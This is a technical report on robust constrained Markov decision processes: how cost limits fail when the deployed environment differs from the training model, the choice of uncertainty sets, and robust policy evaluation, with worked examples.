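# Robust constrained Markov decision processes: keeping cost limits when the environment differs from the model

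## Constrained decision processes and how a cost limit fails after deployment

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) models an agent that acts step by step, collects reward, and must keep a separate running total, the cost, under a fixed limit. It suits tasks that are hard to describe with a single score. For example, a search-and-rescue drone has to cover ground and also get back to its charger before the battery runs out, and a communication network has to carry traffic within limits on power and delay. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) gives both examples and explains that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, may keep to the limit in training but break it after deployment because the two environments differ.

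Robust CMDPs address that difficulty by requiring the limit to hold in every environment from a chosen collection, called the uncertainty set. Robust decision processes without cost limits have been an active field since the mid-2000s, and the theory of cost limits in a single known environment is older. Combining the two has proved much harder than either alone. The ordinary CMDP comes first here because the geometry that makes it easy to solve also leaves its solutions with no margin for error.

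### The model and the limit

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines the underlying model with a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a transition kernel P, and an initial distribution p₀. The kernel gives the probability P(s′|s,a) that the next state is s′ after action a is taken in state s, and p₀ gives the probability of starting in each state. The process is called "Markov" because the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability of each action, and it is stationary if those probabilities depend only on the current state.

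Every step brings a reward r(s,a) and a cost c(s,a). A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks whatever arrives later, so that an amount received at step t counts γᵗ times its face value. One can also read γ as a chance of survival: if the process stops with probability 1−γ at each step, it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average. That number is the effective horizon, and at γ = 0.99 it is 100 steps. The expected discounted reward and cost of a policy are then

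R(π,P) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ] and C(π,P) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ],

and the CMDP is the problem

maximise R(π,P) over all policies π, subject to C(π,P) ≤ d.

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. If each step costs between 0 and 1, the total lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), and *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) takes the threshold d from that range. Some papers, including that of Sun and colleagues, instead require a "utility" to stay above a threshold. Jiang and Ye show that the two forms are equivalent, since replacing c with 1−c and the threshold with 1/(1−γ) minus its old value converts one into the other. The limit applies to an average over many runs, so individual runs of a feasible policy can still cost more than d.

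### A hazard of one in a thousand

The smallest useful example has two states. The safe state costs nothing. At each step it leads with probability q to a failed state, which costs 1 per step and has no exit. The process is still in the safe state at step t with probability (1−q)ᵗ, so the expected cost is

C = Σₜ γᵗ (1 − (1−q)ᵗ) = 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ+γq) = γq / ((1−γ)(1−γ+γq)).

With γ = 0.99 and a limit of d = 10, small changes in q matter a great deal.

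| Hazard q per step | Discounted steps in the safe state | Expected cost | Limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 95.3 | 4.7 | met |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 9.0 | met |
| 0.002 | 83.5 | 16.5 | broken |
| 0.005 | 66.9 | 33.1 | broken |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 49.7 | broken |

Suppose a simulator sets q = 0.001, and the policy's cost there is 10 per cent below the limit. If the true hazard is 0.002, the same policy exceeds the limit by 65 per cent. Its cost reaches the limit at q ≈ 0.00112, so underestimating this one probability by about 0.00012 is enough to use up the margin.

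The kernel used for training is the nominal model. The CMDP formula refers to no other kernel, so a solver that reports a feasible policy has checked feasibility only under the nominal model. The user wants the cost limit to hold in the real environment, whose kernel is P*. *SPiDR* (2025) defines the task of safe transfer as learning a policy entirely in a simulator such that C(π,P*) ≤ d.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

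The hazard example contained no decisions. When an agent has to choose actions, the total reward depends on products of the policy's action probabilities in different states, because these probabilities multiply along a trajectory. Grand-Clément gives a five-state example in which the return contains such products, and points out that the return need not be concave, which makes it hard to maximize in general.

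A change of variables removes the trouble. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted time that the agent spends in each pair of state and action:

μ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

The entries of μ add up to 1/(1−γ). In the hazard example at q = 0.001, the 100 discounted steps divide into 91.0 in the safe state and 9.0 in the failed state. Reward and cost are the weighted sums Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) and Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a), both linear in μ.

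Not every table of numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. Time spent in a state has to come from somewhere, either from starting there or from flowing in:

Σₐ μ(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a) for every state s′, with μ ≥ 0.

The flow equations are linear, and their non-negative solutions form a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces. Each point corresponds to a stationary policy in which π(a|s) is μ(s,a) divided by the total of μ over all actions in state s. In states that the agent never reaches, the policy can choose any action. Policies that remember the past therefore do no better than stationary ones. The CMDP can be written as a linear program that maximises a linear function of μ subject to the flow equations and the constraint Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d. Standard software solves such programs efficiently.

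Without the cost limit, some corner of the polytope is optimal, and the corners correspond to deterministic policies. The limit cuts through the polytope and creates new corners partway along the old edges, where the policy has to randomise. Suppose the agent can go fast or slow in the safe state. Going fast earns a reward of 1 and leads to failure with probability 0.002, while going slow earns nothing and never fails. Always going fast brings a reward of 83.5 at a cost of 16.5, which is over the limit of 10. Always going slow is the only deterministic policy within the limit, and it has zero reward and zero cost. Going fast with probability 0.561 gives an overall hazard of 0.00112, a cost of exactly 10 and a reward of 50.5.

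The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes two ways CMDPs differ from ordinary decision processes. First, the best stationary policy in a CMDP can depend on the initial distribution, because the limit applies to the cost averaged over that distribution, whereas an ordinary process has a single deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Second, deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of limits is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly on all large instances. The proof encodes the problem of finding a cycle through every vertex of a graph. If the agent may randomise, the same question reduces to checking whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

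### Lagrangian, Slater's condition and strong duality

Many learning algorithms never write down the linear program, because it needs the kernel P explicitly and has a variable for every state and action. They turn the limit into a price. With a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

L(π,λ) = R(π,P) − λ (C(π,P) − d).

For a fixed λ, maximizing the Lagrangian L means solving an ordinary decision process with reward r − λc, plus the constant λd, so any standard method applies. Let D(λ) be the largest value of L over all policies. A feasible policy has C ≤ d, so its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward, and D(λ) is never below the best constrained reward. The dual problem is to find the λ that minimizes D(λ). The duality gap is the difference between this minimum and the best constrained reward, and strong duality means that the gap is zero.

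In the example with two actions, going fast adds 5.05 units of reward per unit of cost. If λ is below 5.05, the agent should always go fast, and D(λ) = 83.5 − 6.5λ. If λ is above 5.05, it should always go slow, and D(λ) = 10λ. The two lines meet at λ = 5.05, where D equals 50.5, the reward of the constrained optimum.

The agreement holds for CMDPs in general. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove it in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* by considering how the best achievable reward varies with the limit. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits gives the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's reward is the average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two limits. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limit. A straight line touches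 its graph from above at d, and the slope of that line is the optimal multiplier.

The touching line can be vertical, in which case no finite multiplier matches it. Slater's condition excludes this case by assuming that some policy satisfies the limit strictly, C(π,P) < d. Paternain and colleagues need the condition because they allow continuous states and actions. With finitely many of each, linear programming theory guarantees that there is no duality gap as long as a feasible policy exists, and Slater's condition only keeps the optimal multipliers bounded. The result predates its use in machine learning. In the 1990s, Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that the linear program and its dual have no gap under appropriate conditions.

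Even with strong duality, solving the ordinary decision process for the optimal multiplier may return an infeasible policy. At the optimal multiplier in the example, λ = 5.05, every policy has the same Lagrangian value, 50.5, including going fast all the time, which breaks the limit by a wide margin. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* describes the contrary belief as seriously flawed, and uses the possible infeasibility to explain why merging all objectives into one reward does not remove the need for constraints. The proof of strong duality also assumes a single kernel P, and *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where the duality gap becomes positive once P may vary.

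### The best policy leaves no margin

In the two-action example, the optimal policy had a cost of exactly 10, the full budget. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the full budget is always used when the limit matters, that is, when every policy with the highest unconstrained reward breaks it. Every optimal policy of the CMDP then has C(π,P) = d.

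The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal policy had cost strictly below d, we could blend its occupancy measure with a small share of an unconstrained maximiser's. The blend would have strictly higher reward, because reward is linear in μ and the maximiser's reward is higher. Its cost might rise a little, but would stay below d if the share were small enough. The blend would then be feasible and have higher reward than the original policy, so that policy could not have been optimal.

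A policy that uses its whole budget under the nominal model will exceed it under any kernel that raises its cost. In the example, if the hazard of going fast is 0.0022 instead of 0.002, the policy with probability 0.561 costs 10.9. If errors in the nominal model are as likely to raise the cost as to lower it, an optimal policy breaks its limit about half the time. With many actions to choose from, it probably does so more often, since maximisation favours actions whose danger the model underestimates.

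The occupancy measure also shows why a cost limit can fail after deployment. The flow equations contain the transition kernel P, so a different kernel gives a different polytope. The agent takes only its policy, a table of action probabilities, into the real environment. Because the occupancy measure depends on both the policy and the kernel, the same policy produces a different occupancy measure there, with a cost that the optimisation did not account for.

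Algorithm designers treat unused budget in opposite ways. Fan and colleagues regard it as waste, and their method includes a term that pushes the policy's cost up towards d whenever it is below d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) instead adds a safety margin to the training cost, equal to the probability, according to a learned model, of entering an unsafe state within a fixed time. This margin guards against approximation errors inside the algorithm, but it will be wrong if the learned model is wrong about the real environment. A margin is still the obvious first remedy, and the next question is how large it would have to be.

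### How far the cost can move

Suppose the real kernel P* differs from the nominal kernel P by at most e in total variation at every state and action. Total variation is the share of probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the hazard example, q = 0.001 and q = 0.002 give distributions that are 0.001 apart. Suppose also that costs lie between 0 and 1 and that the policy stays the same. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all starting states, between the expected cost under P* and under P.

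The difference has two parts after one step. The kernels may send the agent to different next states, which happens with probability at most e. The future cost of any state lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so this part contributes at most γe/(1−γ). From the same next state, the two futures can again differ by up to Δ, discounted once. Hence

Δ ≤ γe/(1−γ) + γΔ, which gives Δ ≤ γe/(1−γ)².

This is a version of the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh (2002). The survey highlights that the bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ). An error of e in the cost function would change the total by at most e/(1−γ), which is 1 unit of cost at γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01. The same error in the kernel allows a change of 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99 units. Since the total can never exceed 100, the bound is then almost uninformative.

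Part of the blame lies with the derivation. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that the recursion lets a fresh share e of the probability go astray at every step, until more has gone astray than there was to begin with. They track instead how much the two state distributions still have in common. At least a fraction 1−e of the overlap survives each step, so after t steps the distributions share at least (1−e)ᵗ. Summing the remainder gives

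Δ ≤ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ+γe),

which is the formula of the hazard example with e in place of q. At γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01 the value is 49.7 instead of 99.

No smaller bound holds for all environments. Lobel and Parr prove this with what is essentially the hazard example, stated in terms of reward. In one kernel the good state lasts forever, and in the other it can transition to a worthless state. A small model error can therefore change the expected cost substantially. If the hazard is 0.001 in the simulator and 0.011 in the field, a total-variation error of 0.01, the expected cost rises from 9.0 to 52.1.

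A uniform safety margin is therefore unworkable for long horizons. Guaranteeing d = 10 against e = 0.01 would require training with a limit of 10 − 49.7, which no policy can meet. Even e = 0.001 lowers the limit from 10 to 1.0. The margin is this large because the bound covers all policies and environments at once. Many policies never go near the transitions where an error would raise the cost, and a guarantee that computes the worst case for each policy separately can allow them a smaller margin.

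### Where the mismatch comes from

Sun and colleagues name three causes of model mismatch: a changing environment, the gap between simulator and reality, and adversarial attack. Estimating the model from limited data is a fourth. In each case the kernel differs from P, but how the mismatch changes over time and with more data depends on the cause, so choosing a value for e requires knowing which cause applies.

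Simulator error comes from physics that the simulator leaves out or gets wrong. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, give two reasons why developers accept this error. A learner can try dangerous behaviour in simulation without hurting anyone, whereas in the real environment it must visit harmful states to learn that they are harmful. Simulated experience is also often orders of magnitude cheaper and faster to collect. Running more simulations doesn't reduce the error, because the extra data only describes the simulator more exactly. In *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026), the drone policy's deepest incursion into obstacles averaged 0.1 mm in one simulator and 18.8 mm in a more detailed one, though a smaller set of flights with the physical drone had no incursions.

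Estimation error shrinks with more data, but slowly where it matters most. Suppose an engineer records 1,000 steps in the safe state, sees one failure, and sets q to 0.001. If the true hazard were 0.002, about 41 per cent of such records would still show one failure or none. The data therefore cannot distinguish a policy with a cost of 9.0 from one with a cost of 16.5. Jiang and Ye give the usual worst-case number of samples needed for an accurate CMDP solution as growing with 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error in both reward and cost, so halving the tolerance requires four times the data. Their own algorithm improves this to roughly 1/ε, with a constant that depends on the problem. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) derives a bound on the deployed cost of a policy that adapts to an estimate of the real environment's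 hidden parameters. The bound is d plus a constant times the expected estimation error, so the excess over d vanishes if the real data determine the parameters. With too few data, the limit the user gets is looser than the one used in training, by an amount that depends on how sharply cost changes with the parameters.

Wear and drift make a correct model wrong. The nominal kernel may fit perfectly on the first day, with q = 0.001, and the hazard may then gradually rise as parts age. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues, 2024; main result withdrawn by a later erratum) gives the example of a self-driving car that faces changing roads and weather and whose own components vary in condition. A test at deployment cannot detect an error that develops later, and even a large amount of old data can be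 misleading.

Estimation error or a crude simulator can make the model too optimistic or too pessimistic about the hazard, but an adversary deliberately tries to raise the cost. An adversary who knows the policy will look for the disturbance within reach that raises its cost the most, so the largest cost over a set of kernels is a fair forecast of what will happen. For the other causes of error, planning for that largest cost is a precaution, and how much reward it is worth giving up depends on how wrong the nominal model is likely to be.

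## The robust constrained problem and the choice of uncertainty set

A robust constrained Markov decision process (RCMDP) replaces the single kernel of a CMDP with an uncertainty set, written U. The problem is to

maximise min_{P∈U} R(π,P) over all policies π, subject to max_{P∈U} C(π,P) ≤ d.

The left side of the constraint is the policy's worst-case cost over U. A policy is robustly feasible if this cost is at most d, that is, if C(π,P) ≤ d for every kernel P in U. Such a policy keeps the limit in the real environment if U contains the real kernel P*. Engineers who build U from random data cannot be sure that it does. Grand-Clément observes that a worst-case guarantee on reward then holds with at least the probability that U contains P*, and the same argument works for cost. If there are several limits, each cost has its own maximum over U and its own threshold.

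Iyengar's *Robust Dynamic Programming* (2005) and a paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui from the same year showed how to maximise worst-case reward without cost limits, a problem that Satia and Lave had studied in 1973. Altman's theory covers cost limits under a single kernel. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar combined the two problems in *Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2020) and gave the combined problem its name. They argued that robustness matters at least as much for the constrained cost as for the main objective, because the limit is meant to prevent surprises after deployment. Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues arrived at the same problem through robot control, where wear and uncalibrated sensors change the dynamics, in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020).

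### Robust cost, robust reward, or both

The formula makes both reward and cost robust, but a user may want only one of the two. Mankowitz and colleagues compare this full version with two others. One maximises nominal reward subject to a limit on worst-case cost, and the other maximises worst-case reward but checks the cost only under the nominal model. They recommend making only the cost robust when disturbances are likely to affect the constraint much more than the reward.

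The two versions with a worst-case limit accept the same policies and differ only in how they rank them. The version with a nominal limit accepts more policies. In the earlier example of going fast or slow, suppose the hazard of going fast can be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.003 instead of exactly 0.002, and the limit is again 10.

| Requirement | Chance of going fast | Nominal reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case cost |
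|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust in cost only | 0.374 | 34.8 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Robust in reward and cost | 0.374 | 34.8 | 33.7 | 10.0 |
| Robust in reward, nominal cost limit | 0.561 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 14.3 |

The first two rows agree because going fast more often raises the reward at every hazard in the range, so under both objectives the policy goes fast as often as the limit allows. They would differ if some action earned a high reward under the nominal model and a low one elsewhere in the set. The policy in the last row can exceed its limit by 43 per cent, although it could fairly be described as the solution of a robust problem with a constraint. Readers of this literature therefore have to check whether "robust" applies to the cost.

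### Separate worst cases for reward and cost

The RCMDP formula takes the minimum reward and the maximum cost over U separately, so two different kernels may attain them. Suppose that traffic on a communication network is heavy with probability h at each step after the first. Each heavy step brings 1 unit of reward for the data carried and 1 unit of cost for the delay. At γ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward and cost both equal 99h. If U contains the kernels for every h from 0.05 to 0.10, the worst-case reward is 4.95, at h = 0.05, and the worst-case cost is 9.9, at h = 0.10. No single kernel in U gives both values, because reward and cost are equal under every kernel.

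Each number is still a correct guarantee on its own. Separating them does not make the constraint stricter, since a limit that holds in every kernel must hold in the one with the highest cost. But when an algorithm adds the two quantities, the result may not match the value under any kernel. With λ = 1 and d = 10, the Lagrangian R − λ(C − d) equals 10 under every kernel in the network example, but inserting the two worst cases gives 4.95 − 9.9 + 10 = 5.05. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Miao and Zou, 2022) identifies this as a basic difference from the ordinary CMDP, where the weighted sum of two totals is the total of a combined reward.

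Russel and colleagues were uneasy about using separate worst-case kernels for reward and cost. They argued that reward and cost arise along the same trajectory, so an algorithm could pick one of the two kernels, according to the user's priorities, and measure both quantities under it. Their published algorithm simulates the kernel that is worst for the main objective and updates the multiplier with the cost observed there. In the network example, it would record a cost of 4.95 instead of the worst-case 9.9, so a policy could exceed its cost limit without the multiplier rising in response.

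In *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) take the worst case separately for the objective and the constraints because, they argue, shifts such as estimation errors can affect them independently. That reason is doubtful when one kernel drives both. A better reason is that the user wants the cost limit to hold for every kernel in U, which can only be checked using the kernel that is worst for the cost.

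### Finite lists, balls and contamination

The guarantee covers only the kernels in the set U, so its value depends on how U is chosen. The simplest choice is a finite list, U = {P₁, …, Pₘ}, perhaps with one kernel for each setting of a simulator. Finding the worst-case cost of a policy then takes m ordinary calculations. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding a good policy can still be hard.

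A policy that meets the cost limit for every kernel in a list may still exceed it for a kernel that lies between them. Suppose a valve has one chance to stick, and a pump has one chance to fail if the valve has stuck. In one kernel, the valve always sticks but the pump never fails. In another, the valve never sticks, but the pump would always fail if it did. The expected cost is zero in both. In the kernel halfway between them, the valve sticks half the time and the pump then fails half the time, so a quarter of all runs end in failure. If failure incurs a cost of 1 per step for ever, the expected discounted cost is 24.5 at γ = 0.99. Testing a policy only at a simulator's extreme settings can therefore miss dangerous settings in between.

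A ball avoids such gaps by including every kernel close to the nominal kernel, written P̂ here. For each state and action it contains the next-state distributions with

D( P(·|s,a), P̂(·|s,a) ) ≤ ρ,

where D measures how far apart two distributions are and ρ is the radius. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, list total variation, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence as popular choices of D. With s and a left out, and all sums running over the next state s′, the main sets are:

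- Total variation: ½ Σ |P(s′) − P̂(s′)| ≤ ρ.
- KL divergence: Σ P(s′) ln( P(s′) / P̂(s′) ) ≤ ρ.
- Chi-squared: Σ (P(s′) − P̂(s′))² / P̂(s′) ≤ ρ.
- p-norm: ( Σ |P(s′) − P̂(s′)|ᵖ )^(1/p) ≤ ρ.
- Wasserstein: turning P̂ into P requires moving probability, and the least possible total of probability times distance moved is at most ρ.
- Contamination: P = (1−δ) P̂ + δG, where G may be any distribution over next states.

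Russel and colleagues use p = 1, for which the p-norm is twice the total variation. Their radius for each state and action shrinks as more transitions from that pair are recorded. Zhang and colleagues also let the radius differ between states and actions, so a designer can express more doubt about some parts of the model than others. *Fuz-RL* (2026) divides a ball into levels of increasing radius.

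Under the contamination set, called R-contamination or δ-contamination depending on the symbol for its level, the nominal model applies with probability 1−δ at each step, and otherwise the next state can follow any distribution. Every such kernel lies within total variation δ of the nominal one. The total-variation ball of radius δ is larger because it also lets an imagined adversary take up to δ of probability from the most favourable next states alone, whereas contamination reduces every nominal probability by the same factor.

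### Which hazards each set admits

The two-state hazard example shows how the sets differ. Suppose the nominal hazard is 0.001 and the designer wants the set to include hazards up to 0.002. The table gives the size each type of set needs for this, and the largest hazard that a set of the same size allows around other nominal values. For the Wasserstein set, the distance between the safe and failed states is 1.

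| Set | Size needed to reach 0.002 from 0.001 | Largest hazard, nominal 0 | Largest hazard, nominal 0.01 | Largest hazard, nominal 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 | 0.101 |
| Contamination | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 | 0.101 |
| Wasserstein | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 | 0.101 |
| 2-norm | 0.0014 | 0.0010 | 0.0110 | 0.101 |
| KL divergence | 0.00039 | 0 | 0.0129 | 0.108 |
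| Chi-squared | 0.0010 | 0 | 0.0131 | 0.109 |

A radius can be interpreted only with its distance measure, because 0.00039 in KL divergence permits the same doubling as 0.001 in total variation. The first four sets allow roughly the same increase in every hazard, whereas the chi-squared ball lets a hazard q rise by √(ρq(1−q)), so common events can move further than rare ones. The KL ball behaves similarly. This pattern matches the error in an estimate from data, because the standard error of a frequency q after n observations is √(q(1−q)/n). It suits a simulator that omits a failure mechanism less well, because that error does not depend on how often the nominal model predicts the event.

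If the nominal hazard probability is exactly 0, the KL and chi-squared divergences are infinite for any model that gives the hazard a positive probability, because both formulas divide by the nominal probability. A KL or chi-squared ball of any finite radius therefore excludes the hazard, and the policy's worst-case cost in the example is 0. A total-variation ball of radius 0.001 includes the hazard, and the worst-case cost is 9.0.

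Zeros of this kind arise easily. If the true hazard is 0.002, about 13.5 per cent of records of 1,000 safe-state steps contain no failure. Given such a record, an engineer who sets q to the observed frequency and draws a KL ball around it will certify a cost of zero, however large the radius. The same happens whenever q comes from a simulator that omits the failure. This is a serious weakness for a safety limit, because omitted failures are among the main things a robust guarantee is supposed to cover.

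One remedy is to give each conceivable failure a small nominal probability before constructing the KL ball. With the radius in the table, a ball around a nominal hazard of 0.0001 includes hazards up to about 0.0005. Another remedy is to swap the two distributions in the formula, since Σ P̂(s′) ln( P̂(s′) / P(s′) ) remains finite when P assigns probability to events that have zero probability under P̂.

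Ganguly and colleagues choose the KL ball because it contains infinitely many plausible kernels and has a closed-form method for computing the worst case. Its advantage is computational, because every ball of positive radius contains infinitely many kernels if the state has more than one possible successor and the nominal probabilities are positive. The designer has to weigh this advantage against the events the ball leaves out.

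Total-variation and contamination sets have the opposite fault, because they allow jumps to any state, including physically impossible ones. In the two-action example, going slow never fails, but a total-variation ball of radius 0.001 around both actions gives it a hazard of 0.001, which uses up 9.0 of the budget of 10. The robust policy can then go fast with probability only 0.061, for a nominal reward of 6.0. A KL ball of radius 0.00022 also raises the hazard of going fast to 0.003 but leaves going slow free of risk, so the policy can still go fast with probability 0.374, for a reward of 34.8.

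If moving slowly can't cause a failure, the total-variation ball gives up most of the reward unnecessarily. If moving slowly fails with probability 0.001 and moving fast with probability 0.003, the policy from the KL ball has a cost of 14.8, which exceeds the limit. The nominal kernel assigns probability zero to failure during slow movement in either case, so the designer has to decide from knowledge of the machine whether such a failure is possible.

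A Wasserstein ball allows errors of any size in the model's predictions, but larger errors must be less likely. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the intuition that the environment may occasionally behave very differently from the model, but a model that is often badly wrong is of no use. For a drone's position, a radius of 0.01 metres allows a 1 per cent chance of ending up 1 metre off, or a 0.02 per cent chance of ending up 50 metres off. The designer must supply a meaningful distance between states, which is obvious for positions but may not be for a list of machine faults.

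### What "distributionally robust" means

Much of the literature uses "distributionally robust" to describe the same problem as "robust". *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the robust Markov decision process as the form that distributionally robust optimisation takes in reinforcement learning. The uncertain distribution is P(·|s,a), the distribution of the next state. Zhang and colleagues use the term in this sense. Their distributionally robust constrained problem takes the worst case over a ball around a nominal kernel, for the objective and for each constraint. The rest of this report uses "robust" for both terms.

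Operations researchers also use the phrase for a problem in which the kernel itself is random and the probability distribution that generates it is uncertain. Grand-Clément shows that this problem often reduces to an ordinary robust one. If the environment draws a fresh kernel at every step, independently for each state and without revealing it to the agent, the expected total depends only on the average kernel. When the set of possible averages is closed and convex, it becomes the uncertainty set of the ordinary robust problem.

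The reduction fails if the environment draws the kernel once and keeps it. Suppose the hazard is 0.001 or 0.003 with equal probability. Redrawing it at every step is equivalent to a constant hazard of 0.002, with an expected cost of 16.5. Drawing it once gives an expected cost of either 9.0 or 22.9, which averages about 16.0. Both 16.5 and 16.0 are below a limit of 20, but when the hazard is drawn once, half of all deployments have an expected cost of 22.9. An RCMDP with both hazards in U would reject the policy.

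Wasserstein balls appear in both kinds of problem, sometimes around a next-state distribution and sometimes around a distribution over kernels, so readers cannot tell from the ball's name alone which guarantee a paper offers.

### Rectangular sets

The balls above restrict one state and action at a time. A full uncertainty set must also specify which combinations of these choices can occur together, and the usual answer is all of them. A set is sa-rectangular if it is the product of separate sets for every state and action:

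U = ×_{s,a} U(s,a).

An adversary can then choose the worst next-state distribution independently for each state and action. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) describes this adversary as one who sees the agent's action before choosing the transition.

An s-rectangular set is a product over states only:

U = ×_s U(s).

An s-rectangular set keeps choices in different states independent but may link the actions within a state. In the two-action example, the set could require the total-variation changes to going fast and going slow to add up to at most 0.001. The adversary knows the policy's probabilities but must divide this total between the actions before the agent's action is drawn. It does most damage by putting all of the change on the more likely action. The robust policy can then go fast with probability 0.122, twice the 0.061 possible when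 each action had its own limit. Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

Many physical uncertainties are not rectangular in either sense. Suppose a robot pushes a crate along a route that alternates between a smooth ramp and a rough floor, and nobody knows the friction of the crate's base. With low friction, the crate slides off with probability 0.003 on each ramp step, and it tips over with probability 0.001 on each floor step. With high friction, these two probabilities swap. The set has two members:

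U = { (0.003, 0.001), (0.001, 0.003) }.

The set is not s-rectangular, because the hazard on the ramp determines the hazard on the floor. The smallest rectangular set that contains it also includes (0.001, 0.001) and (0.003, 0.003), and the second of these would require low friction on the ramp and high friction on the floor. If failure costs 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the expected cost is 16.6 or 16.5 under the two original kernels and 22.9 under (0.003, 0.003). A policy can therefore meet a cost limit of 20 at either friction and still exceed it in the worst case over the rectangular set.

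The figure of 22.9 is too pessimistic if the friction is fixed, because it cannot then be low on the ramp and high on the floor. But if the friction can change at every step, for instance because the crate's base gets wet and dries again, it could be low on every ramp step and high on every floor step, and the cost would be 22.9. Rectangular sets cover such changes. Wang and colleagues define the worst case over sequences of kernels, one for each step, and note that for an sa-rectangular set some constant kernel is as bad as any sequence. A robustly feasible policy therefore stays within its cost limit even if the kernel changes over time, provided the kernel remains inside the set.

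Some researchers have tried to keep the links between states without losing the ability to compute a worst case. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, propose r-rectangular sets, in which a small number r of uncertain distributions w₁, …, wᵣ, the factors, generate all transitions:

P(s′|s,a) = Σᵢ uᵢ(s,a) wᵢ(s′).

The weights uᵢ(s,a) are known and non-negative, and they add up to 1. Each factor may vary within its own set, independently of the others. It is as if the environment first drew one of r scenarios with known odds, then drew the next state from that scenario's uncertain distribution. When two states share a factor, a change to it affects both. For example, if r = 1 and there is one action, every state has the same next-state distribution. An s-rectangular set cannot express this unless the distribution is known. Any sa-rectangular set can be written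 in the new form by giving each state-action pair its own factor, but some s-rectangular sets cannot.

*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) proves that an r-rectangular set and the smallest rectangular set containing it give every stationary policy the same worst-case value if costs depend only on the current state and action, as they do in the CMDP defined earlier. The links between states make no difference here because the adversary wants each factor to lead to the states with the highest future cost, wherever the factor appears. Letting the factor vary separately in each state therefore gives the adversary nothing new. The result does not cover the crate example, because its single parameter pushes the two hazards in opposite directions. If low friction raised both hazards, separating the states would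 leave the worst-case cost unchanged there too.

The main reason for accepting rectangular sets is computational. Finding the worst case of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets, even convex ones with flat faces. Dynamic programming, which works backwards from the value of each next state, applies to rectangular sets because the adversary's best choice in one state never conflicts with its best choice in another. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that s-rectangular sets, which include the sa-rectangular ones, are the only sets for which this method works whatever the rewards.

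## Computing the worst-case cost of a policy

Robust policy evaluation means computing the worst-case cost of a fixed stationary policy π. Let W(s) be the largest expected discounted cost of π from state s over all kernels in an sa-rectangular set U. The policy's worst-case cost is the average of W(s) over the initial distribution.

### The robust Bellman equation

The values W(s) satisfy

W(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ c(s,a) + γ max_{p∈U(s,a)} Σ_{s′} p(s′) W(s′) ] for every state s.

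Without the maximum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation, in which the cost from the current state onward equals the cost of the current step plus the discounted cost from the next state onward. The maximum represents an adversary choosing the next-state distribution. If the set isn't closed, a supremum replaces the maximum. For an s-rectangular set, the maximum goes outside the sum over actions because the adversary chooses the distributions for all actions in a state together.

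Let T be the operation that takes any table of guesses v and returns the right-hand side with v in place of W. Applying T repeatedly leads to W from any starting guess, because T is a contraction. To see this, take two tables v and w that differ by at most D in any state. For every distribution p,

Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≤ Σ p(s′) w(s′) + D,

since an average of differences can't exceed the largest difference. Maximising both sides over U(s,a), discounting, and averaging over actions gives (Tv)(s) ≤ (Tw)(s) + γD. The same holds with v and w swapped, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γD. Each application therefore shrinks the error by a factor of at least γ, and only one table solves the equation.

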